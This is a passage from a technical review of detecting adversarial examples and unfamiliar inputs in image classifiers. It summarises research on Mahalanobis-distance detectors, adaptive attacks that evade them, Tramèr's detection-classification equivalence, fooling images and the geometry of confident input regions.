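For an image with features h, their score is

M(h) = max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean of the training features in class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how much the features vary around their class means in each direction. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, so a very negative score indicates an unusual image.

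Suppose that in both classes of the toy example the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second of 0.5. The spoon at (1, 1) is 7 units from the cat centre, all along the first feature, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 7²/4 = 12.25. A point at (8, 4) is only 3 units from the cat centre, but along the second feature, so its squared distance is 3²/0.25 = 36, which makes it more unusual for a cat than the spoon is. The strongly attacked cat has a squared distance of only 1.06 from the lorry centre, less than the average of 2 for genuine lorries.

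Lee and colleagues justified the formula with a link to softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and shared covariance Σ, the log of the class density is, up to a constant,

−½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term reflects how unusual the features are overall. It is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, but the Mahalanobis score keeps it. The remaining terms are linear in h, like a logit. This link to softmax doesn't prove that real features are Gaussian, but a classifier that picked the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the original network.

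*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignored class labels detected both unfamiliar images and adversarial examples almost as well as the original. The detector therefore seems to depend more on whether an image's features look typical of the training data than on whether they fit the assigned class.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, the basic score rejected only 54.5 per cent of house numbers, though softmax confidence rejected 32.5 per cent. Two additions raised the basic score's rejection rate to 96.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues adjusted each image slightly to improve its score, which helped to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They also combined scores from several layers in a weighted sum.

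The weights complicate the claim of one test for both problems, because Lee and colleagues normally chose them using examples of the kind of input the detector would face. They also tried choosing all the settings using only familiar images and single-step gradient attacks. The table compares the resulting AUROC values for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. LSUN contains pictures of scenes.

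| Input to detect | CIFAR-10, tuned on the same kind | CIFAR-10, tuned on single-step attacks | CIFAR-100, tuned on the same kind | CIFAR-100, tuned on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 99.1% | 95.5% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| LSUN | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 82.3% |
| Single-step attack | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 98.9% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
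| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8% | 93.9% | 91.8% | 91.0% |

With separate tuning, the detector did well on every kind of input and outperformed a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality on most attacks. Single-step tuning is the fairer test of a single detector, because the weights stay the same for all inputs. Tuned this way, the detector still worked well on CIFAR-10, except against DeepFool attacks, but it became much worse at recognising unfamiliar images on CIFAR-100. The share of house numbers it caught there fell from 91.9 to 41.9 per cent at the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images.

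The best layer for detection also varied with the input. Early layers often separated LSUN, TinyImageNet and DeepFool images from normal inputs better than the final features did. Bendale and Boult had hoped for one layer in which all adversarial and open-set inputs are outliers, but these results suggest that a detector needs several layers and has to learn how to weight them.

Lee and colleagues left out two harder tests. They did not try the CIFAR-10 network on the closely related classes of CIFAR-100, and they did not use attacks designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

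### Attackers who know about the detector

A year earlier, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. Some were extra neural networks, and others used statistics of the pixels or features, blurring, or random changes to the network. Carlini and Wagner tested them against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew the method but not the trained detector, and one who knew everything.

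Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors could evade all ten. In principle, this adaptive attack solves the same problem as before, finding an image that fools the classifier, with the added condition that the detector must classify it as normal. Against adaptive attacks, five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

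Kernel density measures how closely training images of the assigned class surround a point, so its results are the most relevant to distance tests. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80 per cent of attacked images had a higher density than their originals, although the attacker had not tried to raise it. In these cases, a rule that rejects low-density images would reject the originals before the attacked versions.

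Carlini and Wagner's result seems to conflict with the AUROC of 91.4 per cent that Ma and colleagues later reported for kernel density on the same type of attack. The two papers used different networks and different detection rules. Carlini and Wagner assumed that a low density indicates an attack, whereas Ma and colleagues trained their detector on examples, so it could have learned to flag unusually high densities. Neither paper shows which difference matters more.

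Kernel density did detect attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of the detector. Evading it required changes almost twice as large on average, which people could begin to notice. The most resilient detector used dropout to check whether predictions stayed steady. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew about it had to make changes about five times larger, but these were still imperceptible, and the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

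A distance test can also succeed for a reason that has little to do with adversarial examples. In 2017 Hendrycks and Gimpel found that attacked digits vary more than ordinary ones along directions in which the training images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black borders of MNIST images. Border pixels are nearly always zero in genuine digits, but an ordinary attack changes them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border alone, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. A Mahalanobis distance in pixel space would magnify the small border changes on MNIST, because it divides each deviation by the usual variation in that direction.

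Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property inherently separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. They recommended testing any proposed detector against strong attacks designed to evade it, and on more than handwritten digits.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any robust detector can be converted into a robust classifier. This is a more general reason for doubt than the failure of ten detectors, which does not show that another would fail.

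Suppose a detector either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x itself correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects. Given an input x̂, which may be an attacked image, the classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector gives x̂ a label, use that label.
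2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use its label.

This classifier is robust for x at distance ε/2. An attacker who is limited to that distance produces an x̂ within ε/2 of x. Any input x′ found in the search lies within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector correctly labels every input that it accepts within ε of x, so the label of x′ is correct. The search always finds an accepted input, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

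The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes. If a code can detect any pattern of up to e errors, any two valid messages must differ in more than e places. A message with at most e/2 errors is then closer to the original than to any other valid message, so the receiver can correct it.

Tramèr also proved a result in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input whose label changes somewhere within ε/2. Certified defences, which come with a proof of robustness, fit this relation closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39 per cent accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37 per cent at 8/255.

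The constructed classifier is usually impractical. Its second step searches a region of pixel space for an input that the detector accepts, and because the detector relies on a neural network, no efficient method is guaranteed to find one. A practical detector could therefore exist even if no practical classifier matched it.

Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seem to be limited by training data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on attacked images can learn to classify all the attacked training images correctly, but they still make many mistakes on attacked test images. The construction uses no extra data, so a detector that beat the best classifiers by a wide margin would be just as surprising as a classifier that did.

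The theorem gives a way to check published claims. Tramèr estimated the robust accuracy claimed for 14 detectors and compared it with that of the best classifiers of the time at half the attack size. For 12 of the detectors, the claim implied a classifier with far higher robust accuracy than any known. The table gives four examples.

| Detector | Data and attack size | Accuracy the detector implies | Best classifier at half the size, 2021 |
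|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, Euclidean 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, maximum norm 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The Mahalanobis detector's results would imply a classifier with at least 81 per cent accuracy under attacks of 10/255. That still looks implausible, because the best of the ten leaderboard models in *Auto-ART* reached only 70.69 per cent in 2026, under smaller attacks of 8/255.

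The claim that a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues resisted Euclidean changes of 8.9 to handwritten digits cannot be true. An average digit is closer than that to some genuine image of a different digit, so an attacker could swap one for the other.

The comparison does not prove the other claims false. Training images from different CIFAR-10 classes are at least 0.21 apart in the maximum norm, so a classifier could in principle resist attacks of 10/255 (about 0.04). Tramèr also treats detection rates for particular attacks as estimates of the worst case, though some of the original researchers may not have meant them that way. The most likely explanation is that most of them tested a few fixed attacks, and that stronger ones would have lowered the rates.

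The theorem applies only to inputs within a known distance of a correctly classified image. Unaltered photographs of unfamiliar objects need not be near any such image, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt that a distance test can reject them.

### Unified detectors in 2025 and 2026

In one of the broadest recent comparisons, *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested 16 detectors on four ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers. They tested each detector on unfamiliar images and on ten kinds of attack that were not designed to evade it. The attacks with a fixed budget changed each pixel by at most 4/255. The table gives AUROC values averaged over the four networks.

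| Detector | What it measures | Unfamiliar images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRef | Features compared with those of the assigned class | 87.1% | 59.3% |
| GEN | Spread of the class probabilities | 86.2% | 63.3% |
| ViM | Features outside the main directions, plus logits | 85.4% | 58.8% |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training features | 83.5% | 57.8% |
| TriScore | Combination of three signals | 82.7% | 65.8% |

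The three detectors that rely on the geometry of the features (CADRef, ViM and KNN) scored 26 to 28 points lower on attacked images than on unfamiliar ones. An attacked image is altered so that the network will give it the label of another known class, and this may move its features closer to those of genuine images. If so, a distance test would find little difference between them.

Gursoy and Mansard's own method, TriScore, checks the logits for unusual values, estimates how easily a small change in the features would alter the decision, and compares the predictions for the original image, its mirror image and a cropped copy. It gives the most weight to the most abnormal of these three signals. TriScore had the best average on attacked images in all four networks, but 65.8 per cent is much closer to chance than to reliable detection.

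The comparison also weakens the case for using the margin to detect minimal attacks. A margin threshold caught every attacked image in Yousefzadeh's small CIFAR-10 network, but in Gursoy and Mansard's test, a margin score detected DeepFool images with an AUROC between 52.5 and 60.4 per cent. Their margin appears to compare the top logit with the average of the next four, so it may not be small even when the top two are nearly tied. Ordinary ImageNet images may also lie closer to a boundary because ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten.

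TriScore failed against attacks that Gursoy and Mansard designed to defeat it. Many of the resulting images also evaded simpler detectors the attacks had not targeted, including softmax confidence. Gursoy and Mansard therefore claim that TriScore is robust only against attackers who ignore it.

Whether a detector of unfamiliar inputs should have to withstand adaptive attacks is a matter of opinion. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested 16 such detectors on adversarial examples and criticized most earlier studies for neglecting them. It made adaptive attacks the last stage of its plan for improving detectors, but questioned whether resisting them should be the ultimate goal for this kind of detector. That doubt is reasonable for a system that only receives unaltered images. A detector meant to cover adversarial examples needs to be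 tested against adaptive attacks, because an attacker can adjust to it.

Other recent work extends the Mahalanobis approach or does not use network features at all. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the means and covariances so that a few corrupted examples cannot distort them, and allow each class its own covariance. Unlike the framework of Lee and colleagues, theirs does not cover images from unknown classes. It covers adversarial examples, machine-written text, watermarks and false statements by language models.

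*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises each image with 51 statistics of its frequencies, edges and textures, and gives these to a small classifier. The classifier was 97.8 to 99.75 per cent accurate on the types of attack it was trained on, and 86.17 to 99.6 per cent accurate on other types. These figures measure how well it transfers between existing attacks. An attacker who knew the 51 statistics could try to keep them normal, and Carlini and Wagner's experience with pixel-based detectors suggests that this would often work.

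Several detectors from 2026 were tested against adaptive attacks, though they mainly target adversarial images rather than unknown classes. *USAD* (2026) uses a statistical test to compare a batch of images with clean data, and its attacker has full access to both the classifier and the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on one type of attack and tests it on four others, as well as on an attack that takes the detector into account.

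*Learning to Verify* (2026) tests its own detector and its competitors in the same way, by attacking each one through its own score. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of clean images, the paper's detector caught a substantial share of the successful adaptive attacks on three datasets. The paper's central idea was to guide training with a special signature, but a version without the signature was better at distinguishing clean images from adaptively attacked ones.

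## Can an unfamiliar input itself be attacked?

Most tests of the detectors described so far used altered pictures of known classes and unaltered pictures of unknown ones. An attacker can also alter a picture of an unknown class or build a meaningless picture from scratch. Either input is both unfamiliar and adversarial, and a detector that handles each problem separately may still accept it.

### Fooling images

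Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures that a network would classify with high confidence, and hoped that people would recognise them too. Their program stored the picture with the highest confidence so far for each class. At every step it altered one of these at random and ran the result through the network. If the new picture scored higher than the stored one for any class, it replaced it.

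Every run against a digit classifier evolved images that it assigned to all ten digit classes with at least 99.99 per cent confidence, in fewer than 50 generations. To people, the images looked like static or abstract strokes. AlexNet, trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, was harder to fool by changing pixels one at a time. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 21.6 per cent, although 45 classes had an image above 99 per cent. Images drawn by evolved formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position reached a median of 88.1 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as natural images.

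The formula-drawn pictures often contained some features of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many repeated one pattern, and removing some copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Like the tiger in the toy example, these images seem to contain a great deal of what the network responds to, without the object.

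Some fooling images worked on more than one network. When Nguyen and colleagues tested AlexNet's fooling images on a second AlexNet trained from a different random start, it gave 64 per cent of them the same label. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on about 20 per cent. Adding fooling images to the training set as an extra class lowered AlexNet's median confidence on new ones to 11.7 per cent, but 15 rounds of this retraining did not help the digit classifier.

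Their leading explanation is that a search for high confidence can go deep into the region assigned to a class while staying far from any data, in what Scheirer and colleagues call open space.

### Attacks that start from unknowns

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, applied ordinary attacks to images from outside the training distribution. Given such an image x, they chose a known class T and looked for a small change δ with f(x + δ) = T.

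A classifier without a reject option already gives an unknown image a wrong label, so an attack aims to control which label it gives and to raise its confidence. In a CIFAR-10 network, unaltered unknowns received an average confidence of 53 per cent, low enough for a detector to reject most of them. After the attack, the network gave them the attacker's chosen label with almost 100 per cent confidence.

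The study covered 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and two detectors for CIFAR-10 networks. ODIN slightly alters each image to raise the network's confidence, softens the softmax probabilities, and rejects images that still score low. The other detector uses a network trained to give artificial unknowns nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Both used thresholds that accept 95 per cent of known images. The table gives the share of attacked unknowns that each detector accepted.

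| Starting images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Trained network, 8/255 | Trained network, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Without an attack, ODIN detected more than 78 per cent of the images from each source. It succeeded against attacked noise in only one network, and in another architecture it missed nearly all of it.

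The second detector stopped about half of the attacked photographs, but a better attack would probably succeed more often. Sehwag and colleagues found that their attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change a photograph. With no limit, an attacker could simply substitute a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95 per cent of the time. The attack must therefore have got stuck, and they suspect that the network's gradients gave it too little guidance.

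They also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been through adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 8/255 and targeted either a random wrong class or the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Starting images | Confidence before attack | Success, random target | Success, least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known) | 93% | 22.9% | 5.1% |
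| MNIST digits | 81% | 5.1% | 0% |
| VOC12 photographs | 75% | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| ImageNet | 74% | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Internet photographs | 74% | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Random noise | 52% | 87.9% | 7.1% |

Adversarial training teaches a network to be stable around its training images but not elsewhere, which would explain why attacks on noise succeeded almost four times as often as attacks on known images. Part of the difference may simply be that an attack on a known image has to overcome a confident correct label, whereas the network's initial label for noise is weak. Except on the digits, attacks with random targets tended to succeed more often when the network was less confident beforehand.

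The choice of target matters just as much. With the least likely class as the target, the attack did barely better on noise than on known images. The figure of 87.9 per cent is close to eight ninths, as one would expect if the attack could steer noise to eight of the nine other classes but almost never to the ninth.

The contrast was larger in digit classifiers. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, attacks on an adversarially trained classifier succeeded for 1.5 per cent of digits and 97.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, attacks on a network trained for provable robustness succeeded for 0.6 per cent of digits and 72.1 per cent of photographs. The proof of robustness covers only inputs near the data, so the second result does not contradict it.

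Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, with access only to its outputs. Using about 3,000 queries on average, they could make it classify each of 30 harmless pictures of digits, clothes and noise into any of its four objectionable categories, such as "explicit" or "gore". Someone who uploaded such pictures in bulk could keep human moderators busy reviewing harmless content.

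### Two ways to mislead a detector

An attacker can make an unknown input look known, or the reverse. In the toy example, moving the spoon from (1, 1) to (6, 1) puts it 2 units from the cat centre. A detector with a cut-off of 3 units then accepts it as a cat, with 99.3 per cent confidence. Moving a typical cat from (8, 1) to (12, 5) puts it 5.7 units from its own centre. The detector rejects it, although its label and its 99.9 per cent confidence have not changed.

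The first attack gets an unfamiliar input past the detector, and the second causes a false alarm, which could make a machine stop or hand over to a person needlessly. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) considered both attacks together and warned that leading detectors could fail to tell attacked known images from attacked unknown ones.

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether larger models had solved the problem. Known images came from CIFAR-100 and unknown ones from CIFAR-10, a hard pairing on which people reach an AUROC of about 96 per cent. A large pretrained vision transformer with a Mahalanobis detector reached 98 per cent. But tiny changes to a picture of a crab, a known class, raised its score from about 1,000, which is typical of known images, to about 2,800, which is typical of unknown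 ones. Similar changes to a picture of an aeroplane, an unknown class, lowered its score from 2,800 to 600.

Fort then disguised 128 unknown images as known ones, changing no pixel value by more than 1/255. Each attack targeted the score listed in its row.

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
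| CLIP, comparing images with class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

The relative version subtracts the distance to the mean of all the training data, regardless of class. The other three scores ended below 50 per cent, so the disguised unknowns were usually rated more familiar than known images.

Much of this weakness came from the size of the input. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so the small photographs had to be enlarged, and the attack could then alter 442,368 values instead of 3,072. When Fort attacked the photographs before enlarging them, the Mahalanobis detector still reached 93.1 per cent. Real cameras produce large images, so the worse figure, for the enlarged photographs, is probably more relevant.

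Averaging the scores of two networks also helped, raising the relative version from about 69 per cent with either network alone to 78.6 per cent. Using more unfamiliar inputs did not help, as the ordinary Mahalanobis detector still fell from 99.4 to 34.5 per cent with house numbers as the unknowns.

Newer detectors for smaller networks have the same problem. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked a CIFAR-10-trained ResNet-18 in each direction separately. The table gives the AUROC for changes of up to 4/255.

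| Detector | Known made to look unknown | Unknown made to look known |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.7% | 25.1% |
| Energy (overall size of the logits) | 51.2% | 22.9% |
| fDBD (distance to the decision boundaries) | 58.9% | 43.5% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 74.3% | 74.6% |

Unprotected detectors were easier to fool by making unknown inputs look familiar than by making familiar inputs look unknown. This did not always hold on CIFAR-100, where the energy score fell to between 20 and 23 per cent under both kinds of attack.

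ROSS, Stoica and colleagues' own method, scores 25 noisy copies of an image, takes the median, and gives a bonus to images that score well with little variation. It helps in both directions, but with changes of 8/255 the AUROC fell to 59 per cent on CIFAR-10 and to below 45 per cent on CIFAR-100. The attacks in these tests followed the gradient of the underlying score, so an attacker who took the noisy copies into account might do better. One reason to expect this is that *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) re-examined earlier defences with an attack on the whole system, and almost all of them did worse than random guessing.

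### Large changes that keep the label

An ordinary attack makes a small change and gets a different label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2022) reversed both conditions. For an image x with the correct label y, it looked for an x′ such that

D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

Here D is the distance between the images, and ε is now its minimum, set large enough that a person should no longer recognise the picture. The results resemble fooling images, but each one starts from a photograph that the network classified correctly.

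Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, applied essentially the same idea to four ImageNet networks, using steps that could total 80 of the 255 brightness levels. Depending on the network and method, 43.5 to 94.4 per cent of the images kept their label. Other networks gave the original label to at most 3.8 per cent of them, so only the attacked network could use whatever remained of the object.

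In a two-dimensional plot of the feature space, the altered images overlapped with the originals more than ordinary adversarial examples did. Nie and colleagues conclude that decision boundaries should shrink to exclude such images. But Balestriero and colleagues showed with their hypercube test that such plots are a poor guide to where points lie in the full space.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), a follow-up to the 2022 paper with the same main title, measured how people and detectors respond to these images. Each step of the attack changes the image to lower the network's error for the original label. If the result is too close to the original photograph, the program moves it back out to the minimum distance.

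A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 still assigned the correct label to every image, with about 100 per cent confidence, even when the images were changed by a Euclidean distance of 16. That is 32 times the standard attack budget and not far below the mean distance between two CIFAR-10 training images, which is 19.

Five people then tried to name the objects, choosing one of ten classes or "cannot tell". As a control, Borji added random noise of the same length to the photographs. A second network, VGG-11, stood in for a larger group of people. The table gives the share of correct answers.

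| Length of change | People, attacked | People, noise | People answering "cannot tell", attacked | VGG-11, attacked | VGG-11, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 0% | 96.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 11% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 37% | 64% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 83% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The 8 per cent is one correct answer out of 12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 25 per cent. At a length of 12, people got 9 per cent of 23 images right. Together, these are three correct answers out of only 35, from five people, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between their accuracy and the network's 100 per cent.

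The comparison is also uneven because only the people could decline to answer. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) examines whether some apparent differences between human and machine perception come from how researchers compare them. If the ten "cannot tell" answers at length 16 had been random guesses, one would have been right on average, which would raise the human score to about 17 per cent and still leave most of the gap.

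It is much less clear whether the attack affects people in a way that noise does not. Borji argues that lost signal alone does not explain the loss of recognition, because noise of equal length hurt VGG-11 far more than the attack did. People showed no such clear difference. At length 5 they recognised half of the noisy images and VGG-11 only a fifth, so the network is a poor substitute for people on this point.

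CLIP, another stand-in, recognised attacked CIFAR-10 images more often than noisy ones (66 against 17 per cent at length 8), but recognised attacked ImageNet images less often than noisy ones (33 against 61 per cent at length 100).

### Which detectors notice

Detectors based on confidence or energy flagged none of the attacked images. The attack lowers the network's error for the original label and so raises its confidence in that label, which makes these detectors score the image as an unusually good example of the class. The table compares softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance in the same ResNet-18. Both thresholds wrongly reject about 5 per cent of clean images.

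| Input | Flagged by confidence | Flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, unaltered | 53% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 images after an ordinary attack | 0% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 images after a large change that keeps the label | 0% | 100% |

The middle row agrees with a broader test of 14 models in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). For attacks of 8/255, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 2.3 per cent, against 88 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

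Not every distance in feature space detects the images with large changes. A test based on the angle to the nearest training features flagged none of them. Their feature vectors must therefore point in much the same directions as ordinary ones, and differ in length or along directions where ordinary features hardly vary. Longer vectors would be consistent with the tiger in the toy example, but Borji did not report the lengths.

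The Mahalanobis result also depends on the network. It held for a ResNet-152 with ImageNet photographs, but on a small vision transformer the detector flagged only 43 per cent of the images in one test and at most 50 per cent in another. With changes of length 1 it flagged 1 per cent, fewer than the 5 per cent of clean images it wrongly flags. This transformer had 1.8 million parameters and was trained only on CIFAR-10, so large pretrained transformers may behave differently.

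An attacker who knows about the detector can defeat it easily. Borji had the attack minimise

classification error + λ × Mahalanobis distance

while keeping the change at a length of about 12. With λ = 0.001, detection in the ResNet-18 fell from 100 per cent to zero, and every image kept its label. A second detector, fitted to different images, also missed them all, so the attacker did not need the exact detector. Larger weights eventually spoiled the attack. At λ = 0.05 only 77 per cent of the images kept their label, and at λ = 1 only 11 per cent.

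One variant, with a separate covariance for each class, at first seemed to resist attack. Borji found that its threshold had been set on the same images used to fit the variant, and that it also rejected 77 per cent of new clean images. With a proper threshold, this variant too missed every attacked image.

### Made to mislead, or from somewhere else

The two categories overlap because they are defined by different properties. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) adopts a definition of adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, which concerns how the input was made. Whether an input is out of distribution depends on where it came from, and whether it is open-set depends on its true class. A photograph of a spoon is an unknown input to an animal classifier, and it remains one after an attack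 makes the classifier label it "cat".

Fooling images are adversarial examples if the term is defined by intent, but not if it is defined by small perturbation, because they need not start from a photograph. Images that keep their predicted label after a large change are harder to categorise. The prediction still matches the label of the original photograph, so the network scores 100 per cent accuracy and almost perfect calibration on the usual measures. But if the image now looks like coloured noise, the prediction "cat" counts as correct only because the original photograph showed a cat.

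Human judgement could settle such cases, but the 2018 paper points out that if adversarial examples were defined as inputs on which a machine's answer differs from people's, none could fool people. It therefore defines them in terms of mistakes, which requires a standard of correctness other than people's answers.

A detector may receive both known and unknown images, and either kind can be altered or unaltered. Its rates on unaltered unknown images and attacked known images are a poor guide to its rate on attacked unknown images. ODIN caught more than 78 per cent of unaltered internet photographs but 1.3 per cent of them after an attack of 16/255.

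## Do both failures have the same geometric cause?

Small changes are enough to push photographs of known classes, photographs of unknown classes and random noise into any class an attacker chooses. This would happen if the region that a network confidently assigns to each class extended through most of pixel space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured that region in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, and their results are the strongest evidence so far that the two failures share a cause.

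### The set of confident inputs

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible images x, recognisable or not, with

p_c(x) > 0.9

To sample this set, they started from an image of uniform random noise. They repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the log-probability of class c, resetting any value that left the range from 0 to 1, until the confidence passed 90 per cent. They collected up to a million such images per class.

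They then measured in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix), then

participation ratio = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

Equal variance in k directions and none in the others gives a value of exactly k. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 100/82 ≈ 1.2, because most of the variance is in the first direction.

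| Network | Pixel values | Confident inputs | Photographs of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second estimate, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that matched a caption about twice as closely as real photographs usually do. The images matching a caption of random letters had roughly the same dimension as those matching "a photo of a bedroom".

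The samples from ordinary networks look like noise, so each class seems to include an enormous number of fooling images. If the set of images in a class extends in nearly every direction, it should also pass close to any given photograph, and a small change to the photograph would reach it. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch with human perception "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

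### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with distance, they modelled the confident set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The squared difference between two random coordinates between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so each of these directions adds 1/6. The second term covers the other d directions, where the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre. R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. In the simulation, the semi-axes ranged from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3.

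With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid gives 3,052/6 ≈ 509 for the first term and zero for the second. The distance is √509 ≈ 22.6, almost the same as between two random points. For a 3,060-dimensional ellipsoid, the two terms add up to 2 + (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 13, so the distance is √13 ≈ 3.6.

The formula underestimates the distance when the set has many dimensions because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, ignoring the short axes. In all 3,072 dimensions, it gives a squared distance of about 11, while the simulation gave about 50. The corresponding distances, about 3.3 and 7, are both far above the standard Euclidean attack budget of 0.5. The model explains why a set with more dimensions is closer to a random point, but it doesn't account for attacks as small as those that work on real networks.

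### Eighteen networks

If this explanation is right, the confident sets of more robust networks should have fewer dimensions and be further from any starting image. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy under attack ranged from zero to over 70 per cent. The squared distance from random noise to the confident set was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

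| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | noise |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | unrecognisable |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | these two recognisable |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | these three recognisable |

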